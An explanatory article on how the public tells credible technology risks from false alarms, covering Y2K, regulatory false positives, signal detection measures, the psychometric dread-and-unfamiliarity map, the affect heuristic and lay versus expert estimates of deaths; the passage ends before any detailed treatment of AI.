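# How the Public Tells Credible Technology Risks from False Alarms, and Where AI Falls

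## What separates a credible risk from a false alarm?

People who warn about new technologies have a mixed record. Those who said that industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer were right. In 1977 American regulators ordered a cancer warning on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists now generally agree that it does not cause the disease in people. Nobody knows yet whether some other warnings are right. Most people cannot check such claims themselves, but they still have to decide which ones to heed. Psychologists and risk researchers study how people decide, how closely their fears match real danger, and why some groundless fears spread. Their work depends on a few terms that people often use interchangeably in everyday speech.

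A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a chemical, a machine or an AI system. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A bottle of bleach is the same hazard on a high shelf as on a nursery floor, but the risk is much greater on the floor. Risk perception is how dangerous people judge something to be, regardless of the measured danger. A passenger who grips the armrest through a calm flight perceives a high risk, although the actual risk is small.

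A risk is credible when the evidence available at the time gives good reason to take it seriously, even if the harm never comes. An unfounded scare is public alarm about a harm that good evidence shows to be absent or negligible. For example, the fear that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism spread after a 1998 study of 12 children, but several large studies then found no link. A risk is unresolved while informed experts still disagree about it and events have not settled the matter. AI experts, for instance, are divided on the possibility that people will lose control of advanced AI.

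People can easily mistake an unresolved risk for an unfounded one. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, complain that critics of regulation often treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. Their example is mobile phones and brain tumours. When they wrote, most reviewers had found no harm from less than ten years of use, but had too little information to judge longer use.

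### Evidence at the time, not the outcome

It is fairer to judge a warning by whether there were good grounds for it at the time than by whether the harm later occurs. Suppose an engineer gives a bridge a one in ten chance of failing this winter, and the bridge stands. If the estimate was exactly right, the bridge would still stand nine times out of ten. If the city shored up the bridge because of the warning, its survival is even weaker evidence that the warning was wrong.

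The Y2K computer bug is the standard example of how hard it can be to tell a credible risk from a false alarm. For decades, programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a program might read 2000 as 1900. Engineers expected wrong interest payments and lost benefit cheques, and worried that chips inside power stations and telephone exchanges would fail too. Companies and governments spent years finding and rewriting the code. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put the cost to the United States at about $100 billion. Little went wrong when the date came. Medicare paid some claims late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a few places had trouble with their emergency phone lines.

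The Y2K repairs may have prevented a disaster, or there may never have been much of one to prevent. Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia seemed to spend far less and came through unharmed. But The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that software companies sent their patches all over the world, so people who did nothing benefited from the work of those who did. The tiny sum that critics quoted for Italy covered only the running costs of the government's co-ordination effort, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* Late starters also paid less for the same work. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reported that the price of repairing a line of code fell from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few cents.

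The Center also tried to show that national spending varied less than it seemed by adjusting for the number of automated systems in each country. Its index still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, though the two countries fared about equally well. Cheaper tools may not explain all of that difference.

The senators were right to defend the Y2K spending by what people knew beforehand. They wrote that testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced them that the threat was real and the consequences of inaction too dire. But the evidence changed during 1999. Early forecasts had 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips failing, and by the last quarter of the year testing had cut the figure to 0.001 percent. The economist John Quiggin also uses advance evidence to make the sceptics' case in *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years later. The analyst firm Gartner had suggested that around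 30 percent of failures would come before 2000, because computers were already calculating with dates in 2000 and beyond. As 1999 went by without a serious incident, Quiggin and a few others predicted a non-event and said that most organisations should simply fix whatever broke.

The two sides of the Y2K dispute disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin accepts that the repairs mattered for large organisations whose systems depended on dates, but objects to a programme that had office managers checking microwave ovens. Computerworld reported an estimate by the analyst firm IDC that the world had overspent by some $70 billion, part of which IDC's lead researcher called a "hype tax". IDC put total spending at about $320 billion, so even by this estimate nearly four fifths of the money was well spent. Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor who had worked on the preparations, guessed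 in Slate's *Was Y2K a waste?* that 80 to 90 percent of it was well spent. Nobody has done the research that would settle the question, and Quiggin notes that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

"Y2K" covered several different warnings. The warning about banks and benefit systems was credible given the evidence available in 1998. The warning about household appliances was weak from the start, and the one about embedded chips grew weaker as test results came in. Asking whether Y2K was a false alarm leads to a muddled answer because it lumps these warnings together.

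### Two errors, and how to measure them

Anyone who has to respond to warnings can make two kinds of error, a false alarm (heeding an empty warning) or a miss (ignoring a sound one). It is easy to avoid one of these errors completely by ignoring every warning or heeding every one, but it is hard to keep both rare.

Psychologists separate these abilities with signal detection theory, which they first applied to perception, for instance to whether a listener had heard a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts among the theory's later uses. In this theory, each warning leaves an impression of some strength. Sound warnings leave stronger impressions on average than false ones, but the two sets overlap, because a sound warning can come in a dull report and a false one with a frightening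 story. Each person has a caution threshold, which is how strong the impression must be before they treat a warning as real.

The hit rate is the share of sound warnings that people heed. The false-alarm rate is the share of empty warnings that they heed. Discrimination, or how well people separate sound warnings from empty ones, is the distance between the two sets of impressions. Researchers write it d′ ("d-prime"):

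d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Fifty percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell sound from empty at all. The threshold has its own formula:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

At c = 0, people lean neither way. A negative c means they have a low threshold and readily heed warnings, while a positive c means they are reluctant to.

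Suppose three publics each hear the same 100 warnings, of which 20 are sound and 80 are empty. Public A heeds 16 of the sound warnings, a hit rate of 0.80, and 24 of the empty ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.30. The z values are 0.842 and −0.524, so d′ is about 1.37 and c is about −0.16. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

| | Sound warnings heeded (of 20) | Empty warnings heeded (of 80) | All warnings heeded | d′ | c |
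|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public A | 16 | 24 | 40 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Public B | 18 | 37 | 55 | 1.38 | −0.59 |
| Public C | 18 | 8 | 26 | 2.56 | 0.00 |

Public B is more alarmed than Public A but no better at telling sound warnings from false alarms. It catches two more sound warnings but also accepts 13 more false alarms, as happens when people only lower their threshold for alarm. Public C is the least alarmed of the three and by far the best at telling the two apart.

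Suppose a pollster asks each public how many of the warnings worry it, and the answers are 40, 55 and 26. Those figures don't show which public is best at telling sound warnings from false alarms. Similarly, when a poll finds more worry than last year, people may have learned to recognise sound warnings, or they may have become readier to believe all of them. The poll alone isn't enough to tell which, and a fall in worry is just as ambiguous.

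Counting correct answers is not much better. Public A handles 72 of the 100 warnings correctly and Public B only 61, although their discrimination is the same. A public that ignored every warning would get 80 right, because 80 of them are empty. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a related example from memory research. A person studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says they remember each one. That person may have a perfect memory or none, and a researcher can find out only by mixing in faces the person has never seen. A technology survey has the same flaw if it lists only real dangers, because someone who worries about everything gets a perfect score.

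Public B's lower threshold can be reasonable, because the best threshold depends on how much damage each kind of error does. The extra alarm is worthwhile if missing a sound warning does more than six and a half times as much damage as heeding an empty one, which is plausible for a deadly epidemic but probably not for a faulty kettle. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a compromise from medicine. After researchers found that radiologists disagreed about the same X-rays partly because their thresholds differed, radiologists were told to go through all the images with a low threshold and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one. Warnings could be handled similarly, with a cheap first check before any expensive response.

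The formulas also assume that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal spread. If that is wrong, d′ changes with the threshold, and the problem can't be detected from yes-or-no answers alone. The gap between 1.38 and 2.56 is large enough to remain even if the assumption is quite far off, but a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 between real publics might not be.

### Who decides that an alarm was false?

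Unlike the worked example, real warnings don't come with a list of correct answers, and an attempt to compile one for health and environmental scares ended in a dispute.

Under the precautionary principle, authorities may act against a suspected danger before the proof is complete. Critics say this leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested this claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for alleged cases, found 88, and accepted four as false alarms.

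Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a regulatory false positive if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later science showed with "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk was absent. To decide this, they looked first to international expert bodies such as the World Health Organization, then to national agencies, then to published studies. The full list in their chapter breaks down as follows.

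| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | People or nature were exposed to a genuine hazard | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence was uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Someone raised an alarm and regulators took no action | Vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics looked at one harm and left out others | Nuclear power |
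| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Action against one risk could create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Regulators acted and the risk was not there | Saccharin |

Besides saccharin, the accepted cases were Southern corn leaf blight, swine flu and food irradiation. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected the blight to destroy much of the harvest, but the damage was far smaller than the year before. The Food and Drug Administration was long reluctant to let companies treat food with radiation, which kills germs, despite evidence that the food was safe to eat.

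Swine flu is the most instructive case. In early 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease among those who had received the vaccine. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think that, given the science of the day, it is not at all obvious that Ford overreacted. They are surely right that the warning was credible, but vaccinating the whole country is harder to defend. One government adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, and the official minutes record no real discussion of the idea. British researchers had also given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed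 symptoms, all minor.

So "false positive" on this list means wrong in light of later knowledge, not necessarily unreasonable at the time. The definition also leaves out scares that no regulator acted on, such as the vaccine scare. That is a fair choice for a study of governments, but it means that four out of 88 does not measure the share of public scares that were unfounded.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that worry about false positives is no reasonable argument against precaution, but their study does not show this. They started with cases that critics had already called false alarms. That was a useful test of the critics' examples, but without a sample of all the warnings that regulators heeded or ignored, nobody can work out how often regulators acted on false alarms or dismissed real risks.

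In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) called the idea of counting the errors "excellent" but criticized how the team had sorted the risks. Louis Anthony Cox objected that the team had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when no one had demonstrated any harm. According to Cox, the team had treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values and read doubtful statistical associations as cause and effect. It had also taken an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin, a toxic pollutant, were justified. Such rules can classify even a non-existent risk as "real", and Cox offered this as another explanation for why the team found so few false positives.

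Whether acid rain was a real risk or a false alarm is open to argument. A federal research programme found that most American forests were not known to be suffering, but that some high-altitude spruce and fir forests were. Hansen and Tickner classed this as a real risk, but a critic who had only denied a general threat to American forests could say the same finding supported their own view. Hansen and Tickner went further with nuclear power and counted the price of its electricity among the reasons for caution, although price is a sound reason not to build a reactor rather than a danger.

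Hansen and Tickner concede part of the point. They write that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and that decisions about whether a risk is real are "partly policy judgements". They also suspect that some companies recruit scientists and media experts to cast doubt on any risk linked to their products, whether or not it exists. Each side therefore has grounds for thinking that the other has biased the sorting of real risks from false alarms.

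Some of this is about facts, which better studies would settle, and the rest is about where to put the burden of proof. Hansen and colleagues required high confidence of safety before calling an alarm false, so doubtful cases could not count as false alarms. Had they required high confidence of harm before calling a risk real, some of the 28 would have been classified differently. According to what philosophers call the argument from inductive risk, nobody can avoid such choices, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. MacGillivray (2019) rejects that argument and defends value-neutral risk assessment. Scientists can keep values out of the science by reporting how probable a harm is and leaving the threshold to whoever must act. But anyone who then labels an alarm "spurious" has chosen a threshold and ought to say what it was.

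The choice also changes how well the public seems to do. If a new panel of experts reclassified as sound ten of the empty warnings that Public A heeded, Public A's hits would rise to 26 out of 30, its false alarms would fall to 14 out of 70, and its d′ would rise from 1.37 to about 1.95, even though nobody in Public A had changed their mind. A fair test of the public's judgement therefore has to score only warnings on which the evidence is clear.

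## What makes a technology feel dangerous?

In signal detection theory, a person heeds a warning if it leaves a strong enough impression. The theory does not explain why some technologies leave a stronger impression than others. Psychologists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to rate long lists of hazards. They found that people care about the kind of harm a technology threatens as well as the number of deaths it causes.

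### What accident records could not show

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate how much risk a society will accept in return for a technology's benefits. He assumed that a society that has lived with a technology for years has settled on an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, so its accident record reveals its preferences.

Starr concluded that people seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as living with an electricity supply. He also concluded that people seemed to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. Finally, he concluded that the acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

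Starr hedged these results, but other writers often quoted them as laws of human behaviour. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) reran the calculations on Starr's own data and got different laws. For voluntary risks, the best-fitting curve had risk rising with the 1.8 power of benefit instead of the third. For involuntary risks it was about the sixth power, but that curve had only three points, because Otway and Cohen left out natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. The two curves crossed, so no fixed ratio of 1,000 could separate them. Starr's inputs were also uncertain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

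A deeper problem with using revealed preference to study fear is that accident records measure actual risk, while people act on the risk they perceive, which no statistic captures. Residents may put up with a dangerous factory because they don't know it is dangerous.

### From nine ratings to two axes

For *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged each item's risk of death and others judged its benefit to society. Each gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a risk score of 200 meant the participant judged an item twenty times as risky as the safest one.

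Participants then judged whether each activity was safe enough. They answered that it should be safer half the time, and that it could be riskier only a tenth of the time. This casts doubt on Starr's assumption that society has accepted existing risks. People tolerated somewhat more risk from things they considered beneficial, but the correlation was weak (0.31 in one group and 0.42 in the other, where 1 would be perfect).

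In the last part, everyone rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon death would follow, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how much a careful person can control it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. This method of having people rate many hazards on many qualities, then looking for the pattern behind the ratings, became known as the psychometric paradigm.

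The nine scales overlap. For instance, people who call a hazard new also tend to call it poorly understood. Researchers use factor analysis to replace the nine scales with a few that are easier to take in. They start with the average ratings of 30 hazards on the nine scales and calculate how closely each pair of scales rises and falls together across the hazards. A computer then finds the weighted mixture of scales that captures the most variation between hazards. From the remaining variation it finds another mixture, uncorrelated with the first, and it continues until the next mixture would add little. Each mixture is called a factor, and a scale's loading is its correlation with that factor.

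*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with the same 30 items and almost the same wording. On one factor, the largest loadings were 0.98 for "not known to those exposed", 0.88 for newness, 0.85 for "not known to science" and 0.83 for delay. The average of a factor's squared loadings is the share of the variation it captures, which was 47 percent for this factor across all nine loadings. The other factor captured 37 percent, and its largest loadings were 0.90 for dread, 0.88 for lack of control and 0.85 for killing many people at once.

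Researchers name the factors after the computer calculates the loadings. Fischhoff and colleagues called theirs "technological risk" and "severity" in 1978. By 1987, when team member Paul Slovic reviewed the field in *Perception of risk*, researchers were calling them "unknown risk" and "dread risk". Unknown risk, or unfamiliarity, covers dangers that are new, unseen, delayed and poorly understood. Dread risk covers dangers that are catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and involuntary, and whose benefits and risks fall on different people.

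Each hazard's ratings are then used to calculate its score on each factor, and the two scores are its coordinates on a map. The ratings below, from the 75 people in the repeat study, show how four familiar hazards get their positions. The qualities associated with dread come first, then those associated with unfamiliarity.

| Scale | Nuclear power | X-rays | Cars | Bicycles | Average of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
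| Calm (1) to dread (7) | 5.28 | 2.49 | 2.56 | 1.61 | 2.84 |
| Kills singly (1) to kills many at once (7) | 5.97 | 2.01 | 4.10 | 2.33 | 3.19 |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 2.19 | 3.52 | 4.41 | 5.42 | 4.32 |
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 5.08 | 3.86 | 3.04 | 1.82 | 2.85 |
| Never fatal (1) to always fatal (7) | 5.71 | 3.19 | 4.68 | 3.42 | 4.16 |
| Known to those exposed (1) to unknown (7) | 3.59 | 3.89 | 2.14 | 2.22 | 2.99 |
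| Known to science (1) to unknown (7) | 2.47 | 2.32 | 2.15 | 2.29 | 2.40 |
| Immediate (1) to delayed (7) | 4.39 | 5.74 | 2.23 | 3.14 | 3.59 |
| New (1) to old (7) | 3.73 | 4.90 | 5.70 | 6.42 | 5.33 |
| Perceived risk of death (safest item = 10) | 64 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 35 |

Nuclear power rates very high on dread. In 1978 it was also the only item rated extreme on both dread and unfamiliarity. When the same researchers had students, members of another club and risk experts use the scales, the groups' average ratings were similar, and nuclear power was again at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays are low on dread but fairly high on unfamiliarity, because any harm comes years later and patients know little about it. People dread bicycles least of all and understand them well. Cars are just as familiar but nearer the middle on dread.

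Cars also show that dread is only part of perceived danger. People dread cars about as much as X-rays, yet they give cars a risk score two and a half times as high. Smoking has a risk score of 56 but a dread rating of only 2.69. People evidently know that cars and cigarettes kill many people, even though neither frightens them much.

### Does the map hold up?

People's rankings of the 30 hazards by perceived risk changed little in the 35 years between the two surveys, with a correlation of 0.83, even though one sample was made up of civic-minded Oregonians and the other came from an online marketplace for small jobs. In both surveys, two factors accounted for at least 80 percent of the variation in the nine scales.

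The meaning of the two axes was less stable. In 1978, lack of control and involuntary exposure loaded on the factor that researchers later called unfamiliarity. In 2013, lack of control loaded mainly on dread, and involuntary exposure loaded about equally on both factors. The original axes were also less distinct than their names suggest. In 1978, the dread scale loaded slightly more on the "unknown" factor (0.67) than on the "dread" factor (0.60). Individual hazards also moved. Nuclear power dropped to tenth place out of 30 on unfamiliarity, while vaccinations and American football rose on both axes.

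The repeat study also went against the common idea that people fear what they do not understand. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, together explained 60 percent of the differences in perceived risk between hazards. Perceived risk rose with dread and fell with unfamiliarity, to about the same degree. Handguns, smoking and firefighting, whose dangers are well known, ranked near the top for risk. But this is a weak test for new technologies, because researchers chose the hazards in the 1970s and none were really new by 2013. Only 33 people judged the risks, so small shifts between the surveys mean little.

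Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) built a much larger data set, the Basel Risk Norms, in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. From 10,351 nouns and verbs, they kept the 1,004 that people, with some help from software, judged could be a risk, however small. These included vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. In one sample, 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe 100 items were, on a scale from −100 to 100. In a separate sample, 2,360 people each rated 20 items on the nine traditional scales. Each item received about 150 risk ratings and about 47 ratings on each of the other scales. Using separate samples was a sensible precaution, because people who have just rated something very risky may feel obliged to rate it dreadful too.

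People's ratings of an item on the nine scales predicted quite closely how risky they found it on average, explaining 81.8 percent of the variation in average perceived risk. Hussain and colleagues repeatedly fitted their model to nine tenths of the items and predicted the ratings of the remaining tenth, so the figure measures how well the model predicts items it was not fitted to. Fox-Glassman and Weber had got almost the same figure, 82 percent, but theirs was much less secure because they fitted all nine scales to only 30 hazards.

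The two-axis map of dread and unfamiliarity did worse. Hussain and colleagues analysed the nine scales with a method closely related to factor analysis, and one component dominated. It included dread and fatality, and its correlation with perceived risk was 0.82. The second component, where unfamiliarity should have appeared, explained only slightly more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and "unknown to those exposed" were at least as strongly related to the main component as to the second. Hussain and colleagues concluded that the division into dread and unfamiliarity may be too simple. The mix of items on the list probably contributed to this result. When a list includes both harmless and deadly things, differences in how bad they are will dominate, and finer distinctions, such as the one between old and new dangers, will be harder to detect.

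The paradigm can also fit poorly when applied to a single hazard. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), a study from the University at Buffalo, used three American survey datasets on the COVID-19 pandemic, the mpox outbreak and the vaccines against each. Five of the nine qualities grouped as expected for all four, with catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences on one factor and "unknown to the public" and "unknown to scientists" on another. But for two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

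Control and choice were grouped with unfamiliarity in 1978, were closer to dread in 2013 and were sometimes separate from both in the Buffalo data. Starr's figure of 1,000 has not held up, but his idea that people treat imposed risks differently from chosen ones may deserve its own axis.

### Averages and missing qualities

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg made two objections to the psychometric paradigm. One was that its impressive percentages come from averaging everyone's ratings of a hazard, which researchers usually do before looking for patterns. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between people, so a model may predict the averages very well but explain little about why any particular person is afraid.

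Averaging people's risk ratings can, on its own, greatly increase the share of variance a model explains. Suppose the average ratings of different hazards have a variance of 1, while different people's ratings of the same hazard have a variance of 3. A model that explains four fifths of the variance between hazards explains 0.8 out of a total variance of 4, or 20 percent of the variance in individual ratings. If the ratings of 100 people are averaged, the variance from disagreement falls from 3 to 0.03, and the same model explains 0.8 out of 1.03, or 78 percent.

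People disagree a good deal in their ratings. In the 2013 survey, agreement between raters was 0.37 for perceived risk and 0.28 for dread, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. Fox-Glassman and Weber accept the criticism and add that averages probably make each person's judgements look more consistent than they are. They defend the method because it gives a broad view of many hazards at once and, in their own case, allows a comparison with 1978.

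Averages can help explain why nuclear power meets more public opposition than X-rays, but not why one villager protests against the local reactor while the next one works there. Most of the famous percentages apply only to the first question, though people often quote them as if they applied to both. The Buffalo study analyzed one hazard at a time, so it had to compare people instead of hazards. Dread, catastrophe and fatality still went together, so that cluster is not just a product of averaging.

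Sjöberg also objected that the standard scales leave out a quality he called tampering with nature. Someone may oppose genetically modified crops because they think humans should not alter living things, and none of the nine scales measures that. Factor analysis cannot fix this omission, because it only finds patterns in answers to the questions researchers asked.

Hussain and colleagues looked for missing qualities without having to guess what they were. They used word embeddings, which represent a word's meaning as a long list of numbers. A computer can learn these numbers from large amounts of text or from free associations, the words that volunteers say come to mind when they see another word. Free associations alone predicted 74.9 percent of the variation in average perceived risk. The nine scales alone predicted 81.8 percent, and adding free associations raised that to 91.0 percent,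 so the scales miss something that helps predict perceived risk.

Part of what they miss is emotional. Hussain and colleagues found that the model's errors were related to existing ratings of how pleasant, frightening or sad people find each word, and to how common the word is. They did not test for tampering with nature, so their results support Sjöberg's general complaint but not his suggestion that this is the missing quality. For averages, any one missing quality could add at most 18 percentage points, and the free associations already account for about half of that. There may be much more room for individuals, who were Sjöberg's main concern.

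### How liking a technology changes its risks

Some psychologists think people's feelings about a technology come before their judgement of its risk. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people use their overall good or bad feeling about a technology (affect) as a mental shortcut (a heuristic) for judging both its risks and its benefits.

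This idea explains why, in surveys, people who think a technology is riskier often think it less beneficial too. That pattern is puzzling because people would ban anything very dangerous and nearly useless, so among the activities a society allows, risk and benefit should rise together or be unrelated. Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that people who liked an activity rated its risks low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it did the opposite. But there was another possible explanation that didn't involve feelings. People asked about risk might have subtracted the benefit in their heads and reported the difference.

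Finucane and colleagues tried to rule that out by putting people under time pressure. They had 54 psychology students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, chemical plants and cigarettes. Half of them had about five seconds per rating, which leaves little time for subtraction. If people were calculating, the link between risk and benefit should have weakened under time pressure, but it got stronger. The correlation between students' risk and benefit ratings for each item averaged −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. For alcohol, it was −0.71 with the limit and 0.07 without it. The groups were small, with fewer than 30 students each, and the difference between them only just approached statistical significance when the researchers instead measured each student's own correlation across the items.

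Their main experiment tested cause and effect. First, 219 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology. Depending on the student's group, the texts described high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, described the industry's safety record and its federal inspectors but not the value of its electricity. The students then rated everything again.

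Reading a text about only a technology's risks or only its benefits usually changed people's ratings of both, which suggests that they don't judge the two separately. Students who read the low-risk text on nuclear power lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. The pattern held for ten of the twelve combinations of text and technology, and both exceptions were texts about low benefits.

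The effect on individual students was less consistent than the averages suggest. The texts changed the intended rating in only half of the 657 trials. In those successful trials, the other rating moved as predicted 45 percent of the time, stayed the same 31 percent of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23 percent of the time. Feelings may link people's judgments of risk and benefit, but the two do not always move together. In the 2013 survey, firefighting scored 56 for risk and 59 for benefit, while surgery scored 45 and 75. Across all 30 items, there was practically no correlation between the two scores, although different people judged the risks and the benefits.

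In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the main experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts. Reading about high risks lowered the benefit ratings by about 1.0 point, and reading about low risks raised them by about 0.7. Reading about high benefits lowered the risk ratings by about 0.6. Reading about low benefits lowered the benefit ratings, but the risk ratings fell very slightly instead of rising. The experiment therefore reproduced both the link between risk and benefit and the exception found in the original study.

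Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment proves that feeling is the cause, because neither measured how the texts made people feel about each technology. People might simply hear "risky" as another word for "bad". They might also be reasoning, since someone who learns that inspectors watch every reactor could fairly conclude that the industry is competent and therefore supplies useful electricity. Evidence about mood does not settle the matter either. Efendic and colleagues found the link stronger among people who reported being in a pleasant mood, but an earlier experiment found it stronger among people whom the researchers had put in a bad mood.

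The low-benefit texts may have failed because people know from experience that useless things are usually harmless, or because information about danger stirs more feeling than information about usefulness. Either way, a campaign that argued only that a technology was not useful would be unlikely to make people more afraid of it. A campaign that stressed its dangers would probably also make it look less useful.

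## Do people's fears match measured dangers?

Dread and liking affect how risky a technology seems, but people could still be roughly right about which dangers kill the most. Researchers can check this for familiar dangers because governments count the deaths.

### Guessing the causes of death

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) compared people's judgments about 41 causes of death with American health statistics. In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, saw 106 pairs of causes and chose the one in each pair more likely to kill a randomly picked American within the next year. Because they had to choose between two causes, being alarmed by everything could not raise anyone's score.

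Asked which of two causes of death killed more people, students were right 71 percent of the time and League members 77 percent, when guessing would give 50 percent. Both groups could generally pick the more common cause if it killed at least twice as many people as the other. But most students thought botulism killed more people than lightning, which killed 52 times as many. Only a fifth picked stroke over accidents, although strokes killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined.

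In a later experiment, 70 people estimated how many Americans each cause killed in a year. As a guide, the researchers told 39 of them that road accidents killed 50,000 and the other 31 that electrocution killed 1,000. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) combined the two groups' estimates, some of which appear below.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimated deaths a year | Error |
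|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 183 | About 90 times too high |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 564 | 6 times too high |
| Floods | 205 | 736 | 4 times too high |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 506 | 4 times too low |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 5,582 | 3 times too low |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1,476 | 26 times too low |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 7,109 | 29 times too low |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 23,599 | 31 times too low |

People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Their exact numbers mean little, because people given 50,000 road deaths as a reference point made higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes than people given 1,000 electrocutions. The order of the estimates is more informative, since both groups misjudged the same causes in the same direction. That order was broadly correct, but Lichtenstein and colleagues warned against reading much accuracy into it, because anyone who knows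 that cancer kills more people than botulism will do fairly well on a list this varied.

A second kind of error was that people underestimated homicide by much less than they underestimated diseases that were about as common. Their estimate for homicide was close to the one for stroke, which killed 11 times as many people, and well above the one for diabetes, which killed twice as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Over 184 days, the local newspaper reported 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide was more common. It reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer.

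Newspaper coverage correlated closely with people's estimates even after the researchers allowed for the true death rates, at 0.89 for the Eugene newspaper and 0.85 for one in Massachusetts. As Slovic and colleagues acknowledge, that doesn't prove that newspapers caused the errors, because editors may print what readers already care about. Lichtenstein and colleagues explained the likely biases to a new group and asked them to avoid them, but this did not reduce their errors.

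People were also overconfident. In a follow-up, participants picked the more common cause of death in each of several pairs and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73 percent of the time. Nearly a third of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide.

### Do experts judge better?

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared the public with experts in *Rating the Risks* (1979), using the 30 activities and technologies that the League members had already rated. The lay groups were 40 League members, 30 students and 25 members of the Active Club, an organisation of business and professional people who do community work. The 15 experts worked on risk and included a lawyer, a biochemist and an economist.

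League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while Active Club members ranked it eighth and experts ranked it twentieth. Experts ranked X-rays seventh, but no lay group ranked them higher than seventeenth. The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items and calculated how closely each group's risk ratings followed them. The correlation was 0.92 for the experts, 0.62 for the League members, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students.

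The public's mistakes about death tolls explain some of the gap between fears and measured dangers, but not the fear of nuclear power. League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest item on the list, even though they thought it killed the fewest people in an average year. They were thinking about a bad year. When asked what would happen if next year were disastrous, almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths.

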